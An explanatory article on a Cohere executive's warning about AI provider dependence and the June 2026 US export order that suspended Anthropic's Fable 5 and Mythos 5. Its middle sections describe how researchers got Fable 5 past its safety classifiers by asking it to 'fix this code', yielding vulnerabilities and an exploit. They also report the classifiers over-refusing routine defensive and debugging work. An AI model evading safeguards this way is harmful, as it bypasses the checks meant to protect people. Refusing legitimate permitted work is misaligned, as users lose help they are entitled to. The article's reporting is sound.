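# Michael Pelosi's warning about relying on one AI provider, and the Anthropic suspension of June 2026

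## What did Michael Pelosi say, and what was he warning about?

Michael Pelosi is the country manager for Canada at Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI models for businesses and governments. In the week of 21 September 2026 he spoke at the Nrth Festival, a technology conference in Toronto, on a panel titled "Open Models, Open Future". Seher Shafiq of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, interviewed him. Pelosi talked about what it takes for an organisation to control the AI it uses, and he used Anthropic, an American competitor, as an example. In June Anthropic had switched off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide after receiving a US export control order. Fable 5 stayed off until 1 July.

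*The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reported the conversation on 25 September in *Human Resources Director*, a trade publication for personnel managers. It is almost the only public record of what Pelosi said there; no recording or transcript seems to be available. The setting is easier to confirm. University of Toronto Entrepreneurship lists both Pelosi and Shafiq among the festival's speakers, and *Kyle Lowry, Cohere and Reddit leaders, and more to headline Elevate Festival* (BetaKit, 2026) names Pelosi as a main guest. Both pages use the event's old name, Elevate, which the organisers dropped at the opening, according to *Toronto tech conference Elevate rebrands to Nrth, has plans to expand* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

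Pelosi's argument is available only as a few quotations in an article for HR readers. His words are best kept separate from Dunham's because the two concern somewhat different dangers.

### Models, providers and the machines they run on

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to answer requests. Once training has fixed the weights, running the model requires a copy of them and enough suitable chips, so anyone without the weights has to ask someone who has them.

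Most customers get access to a model through a company called a provider, or vendor, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Cohere. The customer's software sends each request over the internet through the provider's API (application programming interface), a fixed channel and format for requests. Computers under the provider's control run the model and send back the answer. For example, an employer might have a chatbot that tells staff how much holiday they have left. The chat window and holiday records may sit on the employer's own servers, but the model that writes the replies runs in a data centre elsewhere. If the provider stops accepting requests, the employer still has the window and the records, but the chatbot can't reply.

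The provider of a closed model keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only through that provider or a company it has authorised. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and others can download and run them under a licence. Many people call these models "open source", as Pelosi did on the panel, though some use the term only when the developer also releases the training code and information about the training data.

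Private deployment means installing a model on computers that the customer owns or controls. Cohere offers this either on the customer's own premises or in a virtual private cloud, which is a part of a cloud company's data centre isolated for one customer. Private deployment does not require an open-weight model, because a provider can install a closed model under contract and still keep the weights from everyone else.

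### Cohere and its country manager

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, has tried to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by focusing more on businesses and governments than on consumers, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). Its language models are called Command, and it also sells tools for searching a firm's documents and a workplace platform called North. Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*, reports that Cohere will run models for a customer on isolated machines or install them privately, and that it markets private installation as a "sovereign" alternative to American providers. Pelosi was therefore recommending something close to what his employer sells. A week before the panel, Cohere signed an agreement to merge with the German firm Aleph Alpha, subject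 to regulators' approval (Potter (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). News of a $1.6 billion stake for the Canadian government followed in October, as part of a financing round that Cohere expects could reach $7 billion. Potter (2026), in *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*, reported the stake along with Cohere's promise to stay Canadian.

Pelosi leads the team that handles all of Cohere's commercial partnerships in Canada. His Ivey Business School profile lists an earlier career at Google and several startups, and a focus on regulated industries such as finance, energy and telecommunications. Companies in these industries have more reason than most to ask who can see their data and who can interrupt their systems.

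### The off switch

Dunham writes that Pelosi raised the Anthropic suspension while explaining what AI sovereignty means for a business. He said it meant "control and ownership, and having access, you alone, your organization", to the off switch, and added, "No one else." He doesn't name Anthropic in the words she quotes, so the link to the June suspension comes from her account.

Pelosi's definition is useful partly because the term "sovereign AI" is so loose. *Most Canadian execs say sovereign AI is important* (Nichols, 2026) covers a Cohere study in which one in three executives had difficulty describing it. With Pelosi's definition, they can list everyone who is able to stop the system and check whether anyone besides themselves is on the list. For a Fable 5 customer in June, there were at least two others: Anthropic, which operated the model, and the US Commerce Department, which issued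 the order that led Anthropic to turn it off.

Hardly anyone could pass this test if it were taken literally. *Sovereign AI* (2026), a report from the Canadian bank RBC, puts Nvidia's share of the market for advanced AI chips at about 80–90%, and no ordinary company is going to make its own chips. Pelosi does not seem to have wanted that. *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question* (Potter, 2026) reports that at another session of the same festival, he and John Weigelt of Microsoft argued that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control but need not build everything at home. It is reasonable to read "no one else" as applying to the switch, while much of the technology behind it can come from outside.

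Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had made the same case five days after the suspension began. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, proposed three tests of whether a country or an organisation really controls its AI:

- It can adapt the model to its own needs and decide when updates happen.
- Its data stays on infrastructure inside the country, and no outside company can reach the systems remotely.
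- It can move the same system to another cloud or to its own premises, and keep working if an outside company's services shut down.

Pelosi's off switch belongs with the last of these. Gomez himself ended on the question of "who has the power to turn them off".

Elevate (2026) had also presented sovereignty as a defining question for Canadian technology when it announced the festival's programme on 20 May, more than three weeks before the export control order. Pelosi used the suspension as a recent and vivid example for an argument that his company and his hosts were already making.

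### Three or four professionals

Pelosi's other analogy was a home renovation. A homeowner can do the work or hire a professional, and hiring is usually the easy choice. He asked the audience to imagine that they could never do the work themselves and depended on "three or four professionals globally" who decided how and when it would be done.

This complaint about too few suppliers is about more than outages. A provider that never cuts anyone off can still change a model on its own schedule, or retire the version that a customer has built around. Gomez had objected to that in June, when he wrote that providers alone decide when their models change. In an essay that Cohere published on 13 September, he went further and attacked the idea that a "handful" of Silicon Valley companies should write the safety rules for everyone.

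The world is fairly close to the one Pelosi asked people to imagine in its number of suppliers. RBC estimates that three American firms account for roughly 88% of businesses' use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The world is much less close to his picture of customers who can't do it themselves, since organisations can already download open-weight models and run them. Nor can we tell from market share why customers use those three firms. Some may have no practical alternative, and others may just think that those firms do the best work. Pelosi said "imagine", and his picture is better taken as a warning about where things could go than as a description of 2026.

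The renovation comparison, as Dunham quotes it, also leaves out the role of government, which mattered most in June. The suspension happened because a government stepped in, not because Anthropic had raised its prices or lost interest in the job. For the homeowner, the nearest equivalent would be a contractor who has to leave the site because the city has pulled a permit. Pelosi's remark about the off switch does cover that case, because "no one else" excludes governments as well as suppliers.

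### "Just scratching the surface"

"We are not really using AI yet," Pelosi said, referring to organisations. He said large enterprises, governments and smaller firms were all "just scratching the surface". By his account, personal use of tools like ChatGPT is high, but heavy production work involving a company's real operational data is only beginning to grow.

Dunham reports no figures from Pelosi for this, but Pelosi had been describing the same pattern for a while. At a Western University event in Toronto in September 2025, he said that legal and compliance risks had slowed adoption, and that firms that tried AI had mostly kept their pilots to small departments and away from clients (Hemmadi, 2025, *Canadian businesses need a little motivation to adopt AI, executives say*). He was concerned then that Canadian businesses were too slow to adopt AI, and a year later he was telling organisations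 to think about control as they adopted it.

If Pelosi is right that most organisations have barely begun to use AI, their dependence on providers is still forming, and they can choose an arrangement before they have much to undo. That is the main reason for raising the matter now. But it also makes the June suspension weaker evidence of present harm, because an organisation at that stage could not have lost very much in three weeks without one model. Dunham seems right to call the suspension a preview of a risk that enterprises "haven't fully priced in".

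### Open and closed models together

Dunham reports that Cohere deliberately uses both open and closed models. Pelosi said the closed ones suit teams that "don't want to have to think about the indemnity issues". An indemnity here is a provider's promise to cover a customer's legal costs if, for example, someone sues over copyright in the model's output. Someone who downloads free weights usually gets no such promise. Pelosi said the open models are there for people to experiment with and to fine-tune, which means training a finished model a little further on their own material.

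It isn't entirely clear whose teams he meant. Dunham takes him to be describing how Cohere itself works, but the quotation could also describe what Cohere gives its customers. By then, the company had commercial reasons to speak well of open models. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere bets open sourcing AI models will help drive growth* that co-founder Nick Frosst had said in May that letting people use and build on Cohere's technology would bring in more business.

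On either reading, Pelosi was talking about kinds of model. Dunham presents the mix of open and closed models as Pelosi's answer to the risk of depending on a single provider, but the quotation doesn't quite support that, because one company can supply both kinds. Pelosi's stated reasons for the mix are legal cover and room to experiment, and he doesn't mention what happens when a service stops.

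### Where one provider comes in

The warning about relying on one provider is mostly Dunham's. She uses the phrase "vendor dependence" in her subheading and writes that the more a company depends on a single provider, the more it is harmed when that provider goes down. This is a fair inference from the June suspension, and Pelosi might well agree, but the words she quotes from him are about who can shut off access and how few suppliers there are.

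She also describes the consequences for HR teams, which rarely choose the model behind a recruiting assistant but have to cope when the tool stops working. Her hypothetical examples are a stalled hiring pipeline and a coaching tool for managers that disappears halfway through a round of performance reviews. One precaution she suggests is not choosing the biggest model by default. That would have helped in June, when the order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, but a smaller model from the same company offers no protection if the company stops serving a customer entirely.

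The two warnings can lead a buyer to different choices. A firm that divides its work evenly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has dealt with most of Dunham's worry, since losing any one of them would temporarily remove a third of its capacity. It has done little about Pelosi's, because each of the three companies can still cut off its access. A firm that runs a single Cohere model on its own servers relies on one vendor, which is Dunham's concern, but it is in a better position by Pelosi's standard, provided that nobody outside the firm can stop the model from running.

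## How did an order about foreign nationals switch off two models for everyone?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners, or anyone outside the United States, use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify those users, so it turned both models off for everybody. The order did not require this full shutdown, but many accounts say it did. Dunham's report of Pelosi's talk says Commerce ordered the shut-off for all customers, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) says the government ordered both models "disabled worldwide".

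Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's own account of the episode, gives most of the main dates:

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June: Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time and shut off both models that evening.
- 26 June: Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Fable 5 stayed off.
- 30 June: Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
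- 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. It promised to restore access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible".

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the model to defend software against attack.

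The difference matters because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in. Fable 5 relies in large part on safety classifiers to keep users from reaching the underlying model's abilities. These smaller AI systems monitor each exchange and block requests that look harmful. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

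### The letter

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations set these limits for most civilian products that also have military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. If an item needs a licence, the company has to get approval before exporting it. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a licence when Anthropic released them.

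Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That wording does not cover an American using Fable 5 within the United States.

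Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, so called because it informs one company that it now needs a licence for a stated activity. Such a letter goes privately to the company and binds it at once, whereas making an ordinary export rule can involve publishing a draft and inviting comments. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. There had been no such review in Anthropic's case.

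Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly often, mainly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter covered nearly everyone in the world who was not American, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls unprecedented.

Anthropic could have applied for licences, but it had little reason to expect them. Lutnick relied partly on a section of the regulations about military intelligence. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, applications under that section face a "presumption of denial". The section is aimed at military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce used the section to restrict foreigners of every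 nationality. Lawyers also dispute whether the order was valid.

### Exporting something without sending it abroad

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as those abroad, such as a Fable 5 customer in Paris.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* uses the term "deemed export" for sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person who is already in the United States. The law treats the sharing itself as the export because people can carry knowledge abroad in their heads. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled drawings to a Brazilian engineer who is there on a work visa, the designer's firm has exported the drawings to Brazil, even if the engineer never leaves Texas.

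The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* excludes US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders) and protected persons such as refugees from the term "foreign person". The term does cover tourists, students and workers on temporary visas. Anthropic and most of the press wrote of "foreign nationals", a broader term that would ordinarily include green-card holders.

Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* describes reasoning that extends this idea to AI models. Under that reasoning, giving a foreign student in Boston access to Fable 5 could be an export even though the student and the computers running the model are both in the United States. Much of the legal dispute is about the fact that the student sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code.

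The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who are a simpler case, at least if they work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on the weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

The letter therefore restricted access by both location and legal status. Under its wording, Anthropic could serve people without a licence only if they were inside the United States and were citizens, permanent residents or protected persons. It would have needed a licence to serve an American citizen working in Paris, or the student in Boston, who lacked the required status.

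### Why Anthropic could not keep its American users

Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and citizenship or immigration status to keep serving that group. A provider can make a fair guess at a user's location from their internet address, but it has no comparable way to infer their status, which a billing address or credit card doesn't show. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

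Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that compliance had to cover more than the people who log in to an AI service directly. Requests also arrive through APIs, through tools companies build for their staff, and from autonomous agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. When a bank's internal assistant sends a question to Fable 5, Anthropic can see that the request comes from the bank, but it generally can't see whether the employee who typed the question is a citizen, a green-card holder or a contractor in another country.

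With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have asked individuals for identity documents and had companies certify which of their staff were eligible. But the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking it (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Giving even some ineligible users access would have been a violation, so Anthropic could be sure of complying only by turning the models off for everyone.

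Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, also describes a directive about foreign nationals whose "net effect" was that Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Everyone lost access because Commerce imposed the restriction and Anthropic couldn't separate the users it covered from those it didn't. A provider that had already verified every user's status and location could have kept some of its American service running. Few mass-market providers would have verified this, since they had no export-control reason to until June.

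### What officials had asked for before the letter

Earlier that day, officials had wanted something close to the popular version of the story, though that version is wrong about the order itself. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull its latest model. A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the company got a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand slightly differently, as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models from the market.

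Taking the models down would have cut off Americans too. Anthropic didn't take them down, and the letter followed late in the afternoon. It isn't clear whether Lutnick's department expected the licence requirement to cause the shut-off after the phone calls had failed to. At least one official seems to have been content with the result. In Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the letter, an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks.

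### A narrow bypass or a reckless company

Both sides agree that the trouble started with a finding by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to get around its safeguards and identify some software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told Anthropic about the finding. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

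Anthropic says the finding was minor. Its later tests showed that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The company says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block out of caution. The classifiers are set to refuse many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

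Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending software normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Bracy recounts in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

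Anthropic's first statement made the episode sound milder than it was. On the night of the shut-off, the company described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, found by asking the model to read some code and fix it. It didn't mention the exploit code until its post of 30 June. The omission doesn't weaken Anthropic's case much, since every other model it tested could write the same code.

David Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's case. He was a venture capitalist and former White House AI "czar" who by then co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. On 13 June he wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the government had then issued the export control "reluctantly".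 Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once the company had fixed the problem.

Sacks presented all this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand. Other officials, speaking anonymously, were harsher. Lawrence (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that one blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark Bracy quotes, that the administration had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work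 with us".

Anthropic's tests concern what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, while officials were also worried about what someone might get out of it next. Sacks described the bypass as a hole in the barrier between the consumer model and the full abilities of Mythos, and an administration official told Axios that no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, because that model has no Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards.

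Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities. It also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful behaviour, despite thousands of hours of pre-release testing by the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. It doesn't think any provider can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that hardly any new model could be released if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it.

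Anthropic has the stronger argument about how serious this particular bypass was. It named the models it used in its tests, an outside expert who read the report reached a similar view, and Commerce eventually accepted a fix aimed at the one reported technique. The government's wider worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic had spent months warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release.

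How Anthropic behaved on 12 June is much less certain. In both accounts, the company declined to take the models down. They differ on whether it dismissed a reasonable request or received a 90-minute deadline with no explanation, and each relies on an unnamed source.

The Amazon report may not have been the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite *Washington Post* reporting that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The *Post* reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to.

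Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the export control was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial less convincing by publicly celebrating the order. When asked in July about Jassy's reported role, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When committee members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

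### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, who arrived by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts consider impossible for any current model to meet.

The Commerce Department first eased the order on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Lutnick's new letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", as well as for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

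Commerce had cleared each listed organisation and its staff together, so Anthropic no longer had to work out the nationality of anyone there, which was the problem that had caused the general shut-off. This probably also explains why Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. It had a limited number of known customers who could go on a list, while Fable 5 was meant for anyone who signed up.

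Fable 5's return depended on a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says 99.9%, a more precise figure than any in Anthropic's post.) When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

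The fix was modest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the underlying model can still do what the Amazon researchers got it to do, and that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. Anthropic expects people to find more and has invited security researchers to report them. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale would consider how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. If the two sides had shared such a scale in June, they would at least have had common criteria for arguing about how serious this jailbreak was.

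Anthropic also made four commitments to the government when it announced Fable 5's return. It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will promptly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse and report them to the government. It will set up dedicated teams and provide computing power for joint security research. It will also work with officials and competitors towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this extended existing work, since Anthropic had been giving the government models to test before release for nearly two years.

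Lutnick's own list of terms, in the letter that ended the controls, was shorter. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

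## What did customers lose during the suspension?

Most customers lost a model they had had access to for a little over three days, and they could still use every other model Anthropic sold. But one customer told a federal court that the loss threatened its existence.

### What stopped working

Users who were in the middle of a Fable 5 session when Anthropic switched the model off got an error. New sessions ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, so these users could start again almost at once, though with a less capable model.

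Customers whose own software called Fable 5 through the API had more to do. Each API request specifies a model, and requests for Fable 5 failed until the customer's software specified another one. A developer can make this change in minutes if the model's name is in one settings file. It takes longer if the name appears in many places or the only person who knows where to look is unavailable. The customer should then check that instructions written for one model still get good answers from the other. This check was probably easier than usual in June, because many customers would have been using an older Claude model until that week.

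The timing also helped. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 pm on a Friday in Washington (4 am on Saturday in Paris), so most offices had a weekend to make the change, though services that ran around the clock did not have that time.

Nobody could tell customers how long the model would be unavailable. Anthropic apologised that night, called the order a "misunderstanding" and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, but the order had no end date. On Monday 15 June, customers had very little information to help them decide whether to rebuild around Opus 4.8 or wait for Fable 5.

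Customers who bought Fable 5 through a cloud company also lost access, and they got it back slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers. AI Radar, a tracker of Amazon's cloud announcements, records that the model launched on 9 June on Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives Amazon's customers access to AI models. Those customers lost it on 12 June, along with everyone else. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still "being restored", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Access through those companies returned soon afterwards.

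### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a startup in San Jose, California, sells lawyers software that depends on Anthropic's models. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, a lawyer uploads the documents in a case, and the software drafts pleadings, motions and discovery papers (used to get evidence from the other side) in minutes. Santa Clara University's law school describes the company as an attempt to take over the tedious parts of legal work.

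Legion is an American company, but its developers include Canadian nationals who work from Canada. That may be why *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) calls it Canadian. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to serve those developers, wherever Legion was based.

On 23 June, eleven days into the suspension, Legion sued the US government in federal court in Washington, naming Commerce Secretary Lutnick among the defendants. It didn't sue Anthropic. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to stop the government from enforcing the order during the case, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

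Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, and that the model was integral to building and running its platform. It also argued that the order went beyond what three federal statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company said it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, and called the damage "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion said each further day disrupted its product, sidelined its engineers and made it less likely to survive, and that AI was advancing so fast that the company could never catch up.

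All of this comes from Legion's own complaint, which was written to win an injunction. American courts generally grant a preliminary injunction only to a plaintiff who is likely to suffer irreparable harm without one, so Legion's lawyers had good reason to use the word "irreparable". The complaint is therefore weak evidence of how much damage the company suffered, though Legion may well have believed every line of it.

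"Existential" is also hard to reconcile with the dates. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so a platform that depended on it by 12 June must have been running on something else the week before. Legion still had access to Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models. The Next Web writes that the developers lost their ability to do their job along with the model, which seems too strong, since they could presumably still work with the tools they had used until 9 June.

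The claim about lost ground has a further problem, because Legion's competitors had lost Fable 5 too. Legion lost whatever lead it might have gained over rivals that used other companies' models. That loss is real, but smaller than falling behind rivals who still have the better tool.

Legion had reason to fear this second kind of loss. If Anthropic had found a way to verify its users and restored access only to those the order allowed, a competitor with an all-American staff would have regained Fable 5 while Legion's developers in Canada stayed locked out. This outcome was plausible on 23 June, and three days later Commerce began restoring Mythos 5 to a chosen list of American organisations. Legion also could not have known on 23 June that the suspension would end in eight days. Its alarm makes more sense as a forecast about a long or selective ban than as a description of what eleven days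 without Fable 5 had done.

The White House and the Commerce Department didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg, whose report The Star carried. The government hadn't responded to the suit when The Next Web wrote about it on 24 June. Anthropic said only that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the company dropped the case after access returned. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful or whether Legion's losses were as bad as it said. Dropping the case doesn't suggest that the claims were weak, since an injunction would have had nothing left to stop once Fable 5 was back. There is also no sign that the suit hastened the end of the controls,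 because Anthropic and the government had already been negotiating that for more than a week when Legion filed.

Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the case "was never just about Legion" but about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" is an overstatement, because officials had the Amazon researchers' report, though it may have proved little. But her complaint about warning is fair for customers, who heard about the order when Anthropic announced that it was complying.

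### Security teams and a testing institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web. It had also helped look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The suspension order, which was prompted by a weakness in those safeguards, therefore interrupted the work of an organisation well placed to find other weaknesses.

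The Project Glasswing partners, who used Mythos 5 for cyber defence, probably had the most to lose. The American organisations on Commerce's list went without the model for two weeks. The other partners, both American and foreign, waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to them.

If the suspension delayed a security team's discovery of a flaw from 14 June to 28 June, attackers had two more weeks to find it first. It is unknown whether this happened to anyone, and no Glasswing partner seems to have published an account of what it missed. The partners may also have had a fairly good substitute. Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue, and these seem to include Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class that the company had judged too dangerous to release to the public.

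Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that the order hurt the people who defend software more than those who attack it. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, she writes, and the order took away a tool for that work. Attackers could turn to Chinese models, many of which have fewer safeguards and are not subject to American export controls. She cites the conclusion of Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read the Amazon report, that the controls "harm US cybersecurity".

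Rostoum gives a reason to expect harm but doesn't name an organisation that suffered it. Her argument is also weaker for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, partly because of how Fable 5 responded in the Amazon experiment. By her account, the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code containing deliberate flaws, and asked several Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, and helped only when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". A defender who openly asked Fable 5 for a security review before 12 June could therefore have been refused too.

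Anthropic's own defence also supports this conclusion. The company said older models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, defenders who lost Fable 5 could have used Opus 4.8 to find them. No one can easily argue both that Fable 5 added nothing dangerous here and that losing it left defenders badly exposed. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which was valuable to the Glasswing partners for abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

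### What came back on 1 July

Fable 5 was a little different to use after it returned. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. Customers on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, and on some Enterprise ones, could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 until 7 July. After that, they needed usage credits for it.

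The new safety classifier probably mattered more to programmers. Even before the suspension, Anthropic had set Fable 5 to err on the side of blocking more than any of its earlier models. The new classifier adds false alarms in coding and debugging, so a developer who asks Fable 5 to fix a program is now more likely to get an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would try to reduce these false alarms over time.

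Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. Its debugging score on BridgeBench, a benchmark for AI models, fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 after it. If the model itself had lost that much ability, customers would have got back a far worse model than the one they had lost.

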